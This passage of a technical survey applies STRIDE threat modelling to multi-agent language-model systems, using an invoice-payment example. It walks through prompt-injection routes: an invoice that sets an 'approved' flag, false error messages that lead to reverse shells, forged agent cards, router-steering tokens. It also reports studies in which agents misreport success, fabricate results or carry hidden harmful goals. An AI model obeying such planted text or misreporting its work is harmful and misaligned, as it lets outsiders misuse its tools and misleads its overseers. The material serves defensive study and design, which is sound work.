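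It is therefore safer to put a boundary around each subagent. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, which covers open-source software that enforces rules on agents while they run, puts a boundary wherever one agent communicates with another. Its other three boundaries separate agents from people, from tools, and from the systems that publish and deploy software.

### Pruning and ranking the cells

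An analyst can combine cells that would have the same answer. The orchestrator sends all three subtasks in the same way, so nine cells become three. It reads and writes the shared state over one database connection, so six become three. The reports from the ledger and payment agents can share three cells instead of six. The document reader's report stays separate because it contains text written by an outsider. This leaves 64 of the 76 cells.

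Assumptions remove more cells. Suppose all four processes run on one server, so that nobody on the company's network can read or block the messages between them. Information disclosure and denial of service then no longer apply to the subtasks, the document reader's report or the other two reports, which leaves 58 cells. Tampering still applies, because a vendor can change a report by changing the invoice.

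The team should record each assumption beside the cells it deleted because of that assumption. Hernan and colleagues note that the sales system diagram seems to put a database on the same machine as the program that fills it, which may be wrong. If the company later moved its ledger agent to an outside supplier, the team would have to restore some of the deleted cells.

The remaining cells differ greatly in importance. A team can rank them by asking who could carry out the attack, what it would achieve and whether a later step would catch it:

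| Threat | Who could do it | Worst result | Later check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the document reader's report | Anyone who can email an invoice | Payment without approval | None | High |
| Tampering with the shared state directly | Someone with the database password | Payment without approval | None | High |
| Spoofing the user | Someone with a stolen login | Approval of a false invoice | The ledger check, if it still runs | Medium |
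| Denial of service against the orchestrator | Anyone who can email an invoice | Late payments and a large bill | A limit on steps | Medium |
| Information disclosure from the prompt store | An employee with access | An outsider learns the $5,000 limit | Not relevant | Low |

These priorities are judgements that depend on the assumptions. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, combines STRIDE with a standard severity score. It scores an attack that wastes a model's computing budget higher in one scenario than in its general list, because the attacker in that scenario needs no privileges rather than high ones. The two tampering threats above have the same worst result, but far more people can send an invoice than can log in to the database, so the team should deal with the threat to the report first.

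### Threats to routing, state and the prompt

The attacker's three targets each span several elements of the diagram. Routing, for instance, depends on the orchestrator, the reports and the state. The next table therefore applies the six STRIDE categories to each target. In the table, "Needs" introduces the precondition.

| Target | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
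|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | An impostor uses the ledger agent's name and receives its work. Needs: selection by name alone. Control: the harness verifies a cryptographic identity. | A report falsely says the ledger check has passed, so the model skips it. Needs: a model that routes on free text. Control: code requires a result from the ledger agent itself. | A manager denies having received a request for approval. Needs: a log of payments but not of routes. Control: log every request and answer. | The orchestrator sends bank details to an agent that doesn't need them. Needs: subtasks with no limit on content. Control: a list of fields each agent may receive. | An unreadable attachment causes endless retries. Needs: no cap on retries. Control: a small cap for each invoice. | A true flag sends an unapproved invoice to the payment agent. Needs: a flag that any agent can write.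 Control: the payment tool checks a separate approval record. |
| Shared state | An intruder writes to the database as if from the approval step. Needs: one password for all writers. Control: a separate credential for each. | A report contains an extra field that overwrites "approved". Needs: a merge that copies every field. Control: a list of fields each agent may write. | A supplier denies that its agent changed an amount. Needs: saved state with no record of authors. Control: store the writer of each change. | One vendor's prices reach an agent working on another vendor's invoice. Needs: one record for several invoices. Control: a separate record for each. | Long reports fill the history. Needs: a field that grows without limit. Control: a maximum size. | Text in the history instructs a later agent to use its payment tool. Needs: agents that read the whole history. Control: give each agent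 only the fields it needs. |
| Orchestrator prompt | Text in a report imitates the user's approval. Needs: approval by text in the prompt. Control: accept approvals only through a signed-in screen. | An insider edits the payment policy. Needs: write access to the prompt store. Control: a second person reviews each change. | An employee denies asking the model to ignore the limit. Needs: requests saved without a login. Control: log each request with the user's identity. | None in this diagram. Finance staff may read the whole prompt, and no flow leads back to the vendor. | An enormous report leaves no room for the policy. Needs: no limit on report length. Control: cap each report. | An instruction in a report makes the model approve a payment. Needs: a model that can set the flag. Control: remove that ability. |

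The one empty cell is correct only if the diagram is complete, and the diagram leaves out the bank. If the team added the bank, it would notice that a payment usually carries a short reference that the recipient can read. An attacker might use that reference to send prompt text outside the company, so the cell would need a threat.

Spoofing also threatens the approval step. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), which applies STRIDE to systems in which people supervise AI, describes an agent that uses a supervisor's credentials to act as the supervisor. The system would then attribute all the agent's actions to a human. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the supervisor's credentials off any machine or account the agents can use.

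A framework's built-in step limit may be too high to protect against endless retries. LangChain gives LangGraph a default limit of 10,007 steps per run, and agents running in parallel count as a single step. Processing one invoice should take perhaps ten steps, so the developer can set a lower limit.

### An invoice that approves itself

Suppose a dishonest vendor wants $9,000 without a manager seeing the invoice. The attack runs as follows:

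1. The vendor emails an invoice whose text leads the document reader to add a field called "approved", with the value true, to its output.
2. The document reader returns the vendor's name, the amount and the extra field. The orchestrator had asked only for the name and the amount.
3. The merge step, which is ordinary code in the harness, copies every field into the shared state. The flag changes from false to true.
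4. The payment rule finds that the flag is true and selects the payment agent.
5. The payment agent sends the $9,000.

The faulty code could be as short as this:

```
merge(state, report):
    for each field in report:
        state[field] = report[field]

next_agent(state):
    if state["approved"] is true:
        return payment agent
    otherwise:
        ask the orchestrator's model
```

In STRIDE's terms, the vendor has tampered with the state and so gained a privilege, the power to authorise a payment. The harness did not consult the orchestrator's model between the report and the payment, so using a model that resists every prompt injection would make no difference. The vendor also avoided the ledger check. If the company applied the payment rule only after that check, the flag would stay true until then.

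The document reader has to go wrong for this to happen, but it may not take an attacker. Some invoices have a printed box marked "Approved" that refers to the vendor's own paperwork. If the developer told the document reader to extract every labelled field, it might return the "Approved" box too, and the company would pay a large invoice by accident.

The vendor has to know or guess the field's name, which is easier if the company uses published code or an obvious name. The software must also let the extra field through. In LangGraph, a developer could mistakenly allow this by passing the document reader's output directly to the state as an update. LangChain describes an option to narrow the input and output formats of the whole workflow, but this would not prevent the problem because it limits only what enters and leaves the workflow.

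Checking data types would not help either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers declare a type for each field in the state and keep only the fields that agents need to communicate. This is good practice and would catch a word entered in place of an amount. But "true" is a valid value for "approved", and nothing checks whether the document reader is allowed to supply it.

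### Letting only the approval step approve

The repair gives each field an owner:

```
may_write:
    document reader -> vendor, amount
    ledger agent    -> match
    payment agent   -> receipt
    approval step   -> approved

merge(state, report, writer):
    if report has a field that writer may not write:
        reject the report and log the attempt
    otherwise:
        copy its fields into state
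```

The harness must fill in the "writer" field from its own record of which agent it started. If it took the name from the report, a misled document reader could claim to be the approval step.

The approval step is a small piece of new code. It sets the flag when a signed-in manager approves an invoice, or when the amount is $5,000 or less and the ledger agent has reported a match. The orchestrator's model can no longer set the flag. This also stops the attack described in the first section, in which a vendor's document contains a false claim that the finance department has already agreed. The model might still treat the claim as true, but it could not approve the payment.

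Rejecting a report with an unexpected field is better than quietly deleting the field, because a rejection alerts the company that something unusual has happened. But it also lets a vendor block an invoice by causing a rejection. That matters little if it delays only the vendor's own invoice, so one rejected report should not halt the rest of the day's work.

An approval should also apply to one invoice, recipient and amount. If any of these changes later, the flag should return to false. Otherwise an attacker could obtain approval for a small invoice and then change the amount. The system also shouldn't treat silence as approval. Nguyen and colleagues list a threat in which a system goes ahead if nobody answers a request within a time limit. In such a system, an attacker who submits a request on Friday evening with a two-hour limit gets approval before anyone returns on Monday.

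Some risk remains because the document reader still supplies the amount. A vendor could lead it to report $4,900 for a $9,000 invoice, and the system would then pay $4,900 without a manager's approval if the ledger agent found a matching order. The repair also doesn't stop someone who writes directly to the database, because that bypasses the merge step.

### Merge-rule confusion and routing through shared fields

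The "approved" attack relies on overwriting, which is LangGraph's default merge rule. Different merge rules, which LangGraph calls reducers, create different opportunities, as LangChain's documentation and a study of workflow bugs make clear:

| What happens in the workflow | Effect on the field | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| An agent updates a field that overwrites | The old value disappears | One report erases an earlier warning |
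| An agent updates a field that appends | Old and new entries both remain | Planted text stays in the history |
| A step returns an empty list to clear a field that appends | Nothing disappears | A clean-up fails without anyone noticing |
| A step uses a special command to replace an appending field | The old entries disappear | An agent removes evidence from the history |
| Two agents write at once to a field with no rule for combining values | One value is lost or the run stops | A "hold" notice vanishes |

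Nguyen and colleagues call one resulting threat reducer confusion, or merge-rule confusion in plainer terms. In their example, a code-writing system keeps its earlier attempts in a field that adds each new entry to the existing ones. A hostile agent writes instructions to that field, and later agents follow them because they treat the history as a record of attempts already checked. If the invoice system had a "notes" field that both the document reader and the ledger agent could append to, a developer might treat every note as the ledger agent's finding, even though some came from a vendor's document.

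A second entry in the same 2026 catalogue covers routing through shared fields, where an agent changes a value that a coded rule uses to choose the next step. Setting a "complete" field to true too early can make the workflow skip a validation step, while keeping it false can make the workflow repeat. The "approved" attack is of this type. Nguyen and colleagues add that the value may affect later requests if they read the same field, so one hostile invoice could influence how the next is treated if the company failed to reset the state between them.

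The catalogue entries are hypothetical, but similar faults occur by accident in real software. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 reports from 13 frameworks for building agent workflows and identified 783 as bugs in the workflow's own logic. Their categories include corrupted shared state, misdirected routing and approval steps in the wrong order. In one example from NVIDIA, several agents summarised parts of a batch in parallel and wrote to the same field without a rule for combining their work, so one summary could silently replace another. The fault appeared only with batches large enough to produce simultaneous writes.

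About three-quarters of the bugs could not be seen from the connections between steps. They depended on details such as how a field combines values or whether a step requires a certain input. The data-flow diagrams used in STRIDE also show mainly connections, so they can miss the same kinds of bugs. For example, an arrow from the orchestrator to the shared state looks the same whether the merge step copies every field or only permitted ones. Analysts can show the difference by listing each field beside the store, with its permitted writers and merge rule.

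Developers can't rely on a framework's own checks to find such problems. Chen and colleagues tested 135 faulty workflows, and all of them passed the validation built into the frameworks. Their tool, APSIS, detected 84% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 8% of the corrected versions. It also found 36 new bugs in public projects, including a workflow that returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. One of its checks looks for steps that write to undeclared fields, but it would not catch the "approved" attack, because the company had declared the field that the wrong agent wrote to.

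Language models were less reliable at the same task. Chen and colleagues gave three of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of the bug categories. The models flagged 77% to 88% of the faulty workflows, but they also flagged 49% to 67% of the corrected ones. A team that used such a model to search a design for threats would still need a person to check the model's answers.

### How to classify an injected instruction

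Prompt injection fits at least three STRIDE categories. It can be spoofing, because the attacker may pass the text off as the user's or the developer's. It can be tampering, because the attacker has changed what the model reads. And it can be elevation of privilege, because the attacker gains use of the agent's tools.

Published methods disagree about how to classify prompt injection. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an attacker who controls only a website but gains access to a user's command line when an agent obeys text on the page, and treats this as privilege escalation. Bandara and colleagues put prompt injection in the category they add for agents. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz define elevation of privilege as getting past a model's safety training, a definition that covers only some injections.

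*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) separates three things that people call privilege escalation. In an alignment bypass, the attacker gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. In the confused-deputy pattern, the attacker gets an agent to use its legitimate access for the wrong purpose. In permission inheritance, the agent's wider permissions on a computer or service let the attacker reach further systems, as when a calendar invitation led to control of devices in a home.

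The label does affect which control an analyst thinks of first. For the "approved" attack, the possibilities are:

| Label | Control it suggests | Would it stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Sign the document reader's reports | No, the report really came from the document reader |
| Tampering | Restrict who may write each field | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege, as unauthorised power | Make the payment tool check a separate approval record | Yes |
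| Elevation of privilege, as alignment bypass | Train the model to refuse more harmful requests | Probably not, since extracting a field looks harmless |

An analyst who chose one label and stopped could therefore pick a control that does nothing. It is safer to record the attack under every security property it violates, then choose controls by following the attack's steps. Hernan and colleagues give the example of deleting a salesperson from a list, which could count as tampering or denial of service. They choose tampering and tell readers, "Don't get too hung up over the terminology." This works if the team records the attacker's actions in enough detail to test each proposed control against them.

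The style of the injected text also does little to predict whether an attack will succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in a large public competition, commands to ignore the rules, messages that impersonated an authority and instructions hidden in ordinary content each succeeded in 3.4% of attempts. These approaches resemble elevation of privilege, spoofing and tampering respectively. The STRIDE categories help people find threats and choose controls, but they do not indicate which threats are most likely to work.

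### Other STRIDE analyses of agent systems

Microsoft's threat model for its governance toolkit is broader than the invoice analysis but less detailed, with one example for each STRIDE category. Its tampering example covers altered policies, logs and software packages but not the fields of a task's shared state, so an analyst who copied it might overlook those fields. The document does list poisoned context and memory as threats elsewhere.

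Its treatment of prompt injection is more helpful. A separate table lists controls for it from all four parts of the toolkit, including rules that check an action before an agent takes it, approval for sensitive actions, and limits on what the agent can reach while running. An organisation can therefore use several controls without deciding which category prompt injection belongs to.

Whether the toolkit would stop the "approved" attack depends on how the company configured it. A rule that merely allowed the payment agent to send money would let the payment through, because the right agent would be using the right tool, but a rule that required an approval from outside the shared state would block it. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit governs agents' tool calls but not the documents and context they pass to one another. It warns that the toolkit allows every action by default if no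 rules are loaded.

The healthcare study goes further in connecting individual threats. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that a STRIDE list is often too vague for anyone to judge likelihood or harm, so they add attack trees and then score each risk by likelihood times impact, as STRIDE-AI does. They base the likelihood on the easiest realistic route:

| Healthcare risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
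| Wrong diagnosis of a serious illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Procedures nobody authorised | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

They rate prompt injection at 4 for likelihood because it needs little technical skill or medical knowledge. Orchestrator errors get only 2 or 3 because an attacker would usually need detailed knowledge of the workflow and access to internal messages or settings. One of their examples is an insider who removes the allergy check before treatment.

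In the invoice system, an outside vendor can skip a comparable check by email, without access to internal messages, because the document reader and the merge step carry the change inside. A low score for attacks on the orchestrator is reasonable if only insiders can alter its state, but an analyst should first find out whether untrusted documents can alter it too. Nagaraja and Bahsi do consider prompt injection combined with weak orchestration, and rate the likelihood of the resulting risk of unauthorised procedures at 3. All the ratings are their own judgements, which they plan to check with medical and security experts.

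### How likely an attack is to succeed

STRIDE can show that an attack has a route through a system, but not how often a model will go along with it. For the "approved" attack, the uncertainty is concentrated in one place:

```
P(payment) = P(the reader returns the extra field) × M × R
```

*M* is 1 if the merge step accepts the field and 0 if it doesn't. *R* is 1 if the payment rule acts on the flag alone and 0 otherwise. A developer can find both values by reading and testing the code. The probability for the document reader depends on the model, its instructions and the attacker's skill, so someone has to measure it. The repair sets *M* to 0, which closes this route whatever the document reader outputs.

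When no such repair exists, the measured rate matters a great deal. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attempts to manipulate routing succeeded 32% of the time in one six-agent system, almost ten times the 3.4% for the common strategies in the public competition. The systems, attacks and definitions of success differed, so neither figure can be used as an estimate for the invoice system.

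Even a low rate may be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. At 3.4% for each invoice, and if every attempt were independent, a vendor who sent 20 would have a

```
1 − (1 − 0.034)^20 ≈ 0.50
```

or roughly 50% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that ignores one invoice may ignore near-identical copies, while an attacker who can see which invoices the company pays may improve with practice.

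## Experiments that misdirect routing

Researchers have tried several ways to make an orchestrator choose the wrong agent or model. Some experiments assume the attacker can only publish a document or web page. Others assume the attacker has their own agent or controls one the company already uses. These assumptions matter when comparing success rates, because none of the rates reflects how hard it is to gain that control.

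### False error reports

Triedman and colleagues were the first to demonstrate control-flow hijacking, using an attacker who controls only a file or a web page. They tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They used three of AutoGen's orchestrators. Magentic-One keeps a ledger of the task's progress, Selector chooses agents without a ledger, and the round-robin version calls the agents in a fixed order. They ran the tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the Gemini models did not work with CrewAI.

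In the main web attack, a user asks the system to look at a web page. The page leads the system to download a file containing a malicious program and a false permission error like the one described earlier. The orchestrator responds by calling an agent that can run code. The program then opens a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's computer. In the CrewAI version, the page leads straight to the program.

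To count successes safely, the researchers changed the code-running agent so that it recorded a unique string instead of running the program. They worded the error in three ways and the user's request in two, and ran each combination 10 times. Most of these percentages therefore come from about 60 runs:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
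| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45% to 64% for the web attack, depending on the orchestrator, but these do not match the table. The three AutoGen rows for the web attack average 67%, 70% and 77%, which are the figures they report for a simpler attack using a file already on the user's computer. The rows for that simpler attack average 58%, 64% and 58%, which they report for the web attack. They probably swapped the two attacks in one of their tables, so the AutoGen rows above may belong to the local-file attack, though the attack often worked in either case.

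The fixed order did not help, since its average was at least as high as Magentic-One's in both versions of the attack. This is probably because agents in these systems can see part of the history of other agents' actions. The planted text only had to be in that history when the code-running agent's turn came, and the fixed order guaranteed that turn. An invoice system that always finished by calling its payment agent would have the same weakness.

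For comparison, the researchers tried three indirect prompt injection templates from earlier work. These succeeded in 0% or 1% of runs in every setup tested, which did not include Selector. The false error is also an indirect injection by NIST's definition, because it arrives in content that the system reads. Unlike the earlier templates, which give the model a new command, it describes an obstacle to the task the user requested. The attack then works through the orchestrator's ordinary way of dealing with obstacles.

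Safety training in the individual models gave little protection. When the user directly requested the malicious program, GPT-4o refused in 72% of runs and never ran it. In the web attack, systems built on GPT-4o ran the program in 58% to 90% of runs. The Gemini models never refused a direct request, so the attack had less safety behaviour to bypass in those models.

Some of the transcripts show how a refusal or warning can get lost between agents:

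- In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside the code, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told it to run the program.
- In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent wrote its own version, with a comment saying not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it.
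- In another AutoGen run, the user asked only about a harmless file. After describing it, the system explored the rest of the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it.

A more capable orchestrator could make attacks more likely to succeed. In CrewAI, the researchers also tested a longer attack in which the system had to assemble a profile of the user, download a script and send the profile to the attacker. With GPT-4o as the orchestrator, the attack succeeded in an average of 51% of runs from a local file and 23% from the web. With GPT-4o-mini, the averages were 33% and 11%. GPT-4o was probably more reliable at finishing tasks with several steps, including the attacker's.

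Filtering text would not catch every version of the attack. The researchers also put a screenshot of the attack page on a website with no readable text. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, this version succeeded in 42% to 65% of runs, depending on the AutoGen orchestrator.

All four models date from 2024, so these rates should not be applied to current systems. MultiAgentDojo, a later benchmark, provides rates for newer models. The attack also requires a user who sends the system to the attacker's content and an agent that can run code. The invoice system has no agent that can run code, so a false error in an invoice could lead its orchestrator to retry the attachment or skip the ledger check, but not to open a reverse shell.

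### Routers that choose between models

To save money, some systems use a router that sends easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger, more expensive model. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) generated short sequences of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Adding one of these sequences to a query made the router send that query to the stronger model. The sequences did not depend on the query, so an attacker could prepare a sequence once and reuse it with any query.

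The attack worked on open-source and commercial routers, whether or not the attacker could inspect them. The added tokens did not make the answers worse, so a user would have little reason to notice them. A company could not rely on filters that measure perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model, because Shafran and colleagues produced effective sequences with low perplexity.

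The attacker needs control over the text of the query and mainly gains a way to run up costs. Suppose the expensive model costs 20 times as much as the cheap one and normally receives a tenth of the queries. The average query then costs

```
0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9
```

times the price of the cheap model. If an attacker's queries all go to the expensive model, each costs 20, or about seven times the average. In STRIDE's terms this could become denial of service once the budget runs out. If the company placed such a router in front of its document reader, a vendor could add the tokens to an invoice. But the stronger model would have the same permissions as the cheaper one, so the vendor would be no closer to getting paid.

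### Forged and misleading agent cards

An orchestrator that uses agents from other organisations has to find them and decide which are suitable. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025, handles this with agent cards, structured files in which publishers list each agent's name, address, skills and other details. The orchestrator fetches the cards, reads their descriptions and sends the task to the agent it selects. An attacker who publishes a card can therefore get text into the orchestrator's prompt before the orchestrator sends the attacker's agent any task.

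In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could pick out a genuine card from forgeries. They placed one genuine card beside 10 near-copies and counted the attack as successful if the model failed to pick the genuine one. Averaged over five models, the attack succeeded about 82% of the time in each of three domains: travel, healthcare and finance.

These rates need a comparison with guessing. A model that chose at random among one genuine card and *k* forgeries would fail with probability

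```
k / (k + 1)
```

| Forged cards | Failures measured | Failures from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 (average of five models) | about 82% | 91% |

The models did about as well as guessing, and slightly better in the main test. The way Li and colleagues made the forgeries makes this less surprising. Some contained clues, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, or a web address with a suspicious ending. Others differed from the genuine card only in a version number or the setting of one feature. If one card lists version 1.0.0 and another 1.0.1, there is no way to tell from the text which is genuine.

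The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an orchestrator needs some proof of where a card came from, but only weak evidence that forged cards are persuasive. It also assumes the attacker can fill the candidate list with near-copies. A registry that verified publishers would make that much harder, and a company that chose its agents in advance would avoid the problem. The invoice system's developer chose all three subagents, so its orchestrator doesn't read cards from unknown publishers.

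A valid card can still misdescribe its agent. In what Li and colleagues call capability cloaking, an agent advertises ordinary skills but does something else once it has a task. They added one such agent to a system of honest ones and instructed it to invent its results and inflate the numbers. The system never detected it, and performance on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. The researchers also instructed the agent to label its output as fabricated, so a simple check of the output might have caught it, but a real attacker would leave the label out.

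The same benchmark includes an attack on routing that needs neither a forged card nor a dishonest agent. The attacker is the user, who asks for a hotel that suits the flight and a flight that suits the hotel, and wants both adjusted until they are ideal. The orchestrator keeps sending work back and forth between the hotel and flight agents. This caused loops or timeouts in every trial in all three domains. Li and colleagues got the same result in a system built with LangGraph. They then put NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter, in front of the original system, and the attack still worked in 66% to 73% of trials. The requests are hard to filter because an honest traveller might write one. Limiting the number of steps is a better defence because it doesn't depend on recognising the request.

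### Agent cards on the public internet

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for such attacks outside the laboratory. They checked 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found 310 valid cards. Two people independently read every card, then discussed the ten they disagreed on. They classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

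The malicious card advertised an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its description included an instruction to make the agent the top recommendation for such work. The instruction resembles advertising more than a typical prompt injection, so it is hard to detect with a list of forbidden phrases.

The researchers found one malicious card in 310, which suggests that attackers had hardly begun to use this method on the public internet, where there were few agents to imitate and few orchestrators to deceive. The search did not cover private registries or marketplaces. The two readers judged only the text of each card, so they could not have noticed a card that looked accurate but was false. The researchers did not test whether the malicious card had ever changed an orchestrator's choice.

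They did test whether language models could detect bad cards before an orchestrator read them. They altered each of 60 benign cards in ten ways, such as exaggerating its performance, adding skills unrelated to its purpose or hiding instructions in unusual characters. GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the originals. Mistral Nemo, a much smaller model, detected 33.7% of the altered cards. When the alteration was subtle promotion, GPT-5.5 detected all of the cards, Claude Opus 4.8 detected 75% and Phi-4 detected 17%.

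Detection is harder in practice because most cards are harmless. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that the readers had called suspicious or malicious. It also flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. More than a third of its warnings were therefore false:

```
14 / (25 + 14) = 36%
```

That would be acceptable if a person reviewed the warnings, but an orchestrator that automatically rejected every flagged card would exclude many legitimate agents.

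A publisher can also sign a card cryptographically, although A2A does not require it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a signature proves who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true. Signatures would help against the near-copies in *A2ASecBench* if the orchestrator knew which publisher to expect, but not against the cryptocurrency agent, whose own publisher wrote the misleading sentence.

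### How labels affect whom an orchestrator trusts

TrustFork, a benchmark that Mao and colleagues published in September 2026, tests how an orchestrator divides authority among four subagents when one of them has a harmful goal. They examined the effect of displayed identity, a label showing a subagent's model, family and tier (top or cheaper).

The benchmark has 30 scenarios with 63 variations each, or 1,890 tasks in total. In one scenario, a user wants to free up disk space with an installed cleaning tool, but the tool's script deletes more than it should. One subagent receives private instructions to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or seek more control. The other three try to help the user. The orchestrator cannot change any files itself, so it must decide which subagents may inspect the tool, check the work and run the script.

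The researchers tested eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in three coding-agent harnesses: OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi. Not every model ran in every harness, so there were 16 systems. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning the orchestrator consulted as many subagents as the task required.

Their main measure is captured authority. It covers only the runs in which another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky advice:

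```
captured authority =
    contradicted runs in which the orchestrator adopted
    the risky advice or let the risky subagent act on it
    -----------------------------------------------------
    all contradicted runs
```

The rate averaged 72.0% across the 16 systems, ranging from 48.0% for Minimax-M3 in OpenClaw to 100% for Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode. In other words, the orchestrators usually had a reason to doubt the risky subagent and went ahead anyway.

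The 72.0% is a share of the runs in which contradicting evidence appeared, not of all runs. Such evidence was often missing, especially when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult. Mao and colleagues list 760 valid runs in which authority persisted after contradiction. If these are the same events that the measure counts, they make up about 3% of the total, and the figures for some systems may be based on only a few dozen runs.

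A higher rate of captured authority also didn't correspond to a higher final harm score. Kimi-K3 had a rate of 92.0% in OpenCode but the lowest final harm score there, 12.6 out of 100. GPT-5.6-Sol had a much lower rate of 48.6% but a higher harm score of 20.5. A team choosing a model would need both figures, because an orchestrator can follow bad advice without causing lasting harm, or cause harm in a run with no objections.

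Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the runs. On a sample of 96, it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the risky subagent had captured authority. This agreement is high enough to support the broad finding, but not small differences between systems.

### Reversing the family labels

In one comparison, the researchers reversed the family labels, so that subagents from the orchestrator's own family appeared to come from a different one, and vice versa. The orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful labels and 74.6% with reversed labels.

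The effect was smaller later in a task. The risky subagent's response governed what the system did in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. Swapping the displayed model names of two subagents also raised the share of tasks in which the risky one received an assignment, from 64.2% to 79.1%. Reversing the tier labels mostly affected which subagent the orchestrator consulted first, with the risky one consulted first in 33.9% of tasks instead of 12.3%.

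Mao and colleagues attribute these changes to the labels, but when they changed a label, they often changed the models behind the four subagents too. In one example, the truthful version uses subagents from four model families, while the reversed version uses four copies of Minimax-M2.5, one of the weaker models in the study. Some of the increase may come from the different models. To isolate the effect of the label, they would need to run the same four models twice and change only the labels shown to the orchestrator.

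Other results suggest that family matters even when a subagent gives a warning. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of cases when the contradicting evidence came from one subagent in its own family, compared with 3.3% when it came from one subagent in another family. This too is a correlation. In the same-family cases, the orchestrator had more often consulted the risky subagent first, so it may already have formed a preference.

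### Why more opinions did not prevent harm

Among tasks in which at least one subagent gave unsafe advice, consulting every subagent before acting cut the share in which the orchestrator adopted that advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the share in which the risk spread further through the system fell by only about five percentage points, from 28.6%. Consulting more subagents produced more support for the risky advice as well as more criticism of it. When one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

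The timing of the correction made a larger difference. When all four subagents responded and the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it corrected the decision afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, its effects remained in 96.1% of cases. In the invoice system, checking the ledger agent's report is therefore much more useful before the payment agent sends the money than afterwards.

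The harness affected whether the orchestrator received a warning. A safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode and 51.3% in Pi, but only 20.0% in OpenClaw. In one OpenClaw run, a subagent started a safety inspection of a downloaded archive, but a limit on requests to the model kept the result from reaching the orchestrator, and a better model would not have recovered it. Meanwhile, a second subagent installed the archive. The orchestrator checked that the files existed and reported that the installation had succeeded.

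### Hiding, proving and checking

Mao and colleagues tested three interventions with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator:

- **Hide identities.** The harness replaces model names and other clues with neutral labels, both in the list of subagents and in their responses.
- **Prove identities.** The harness compares each subagent's model with a trusted record, rejects any mismatch and tells the orchestrator that the identity is genuine.
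- **Check before acting.** The harness blocks every change to the files until the subagent has made a fresh, read-only check of the evidence.

They scored each system on eight measures of vulnerability in three harnesses, which gives 24 comparisons with the unprotected system:

| Intervention | Final harm, OpenCode | Final harm, OpenClaw | Final harm, Pi | Comparisons improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
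| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | |
| Hide identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 20 of 24 |
| Prove identities | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 11 of 24 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 14 of 24 |

Hiding identities helped most consistently. For example, it reduced failures to notice a security risk in all three harnesses. But it slightly increased final harm in two of them, so it improved the orchestrator's judgement more reliably than it improved the outcome.

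Proving subagents' identities raised final harm in all three harnesses, though the increase in OpenClaw was only 0.2 points and could easily be chance. Mao and colleagues suggest that proof makes the label more credible without making the subagent safer. A subagent can really run on a respected model and still have a harmful private goal. Proof of identity would expose a supplier who secretly substituted a cheaper model, but the orchestrator should not treat it as a reason to grant more permissions.

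The compulsory check improved six of eight measures in OpenCode and Pi but only two in OpenClaw, where orchestrators received less evidence to begin with. The check also slowed tasks, raising the average time in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

Only one orchestrator was tested, and another model might respond differently. The benchmark also places the harmful goal directly in one subagent's instructions, so the results describe what happens after an attacker has compromised a subagent. They don't measure the chance of that compromise, which may be small for an outside vendor.

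### Attacks that need two pieces to meet

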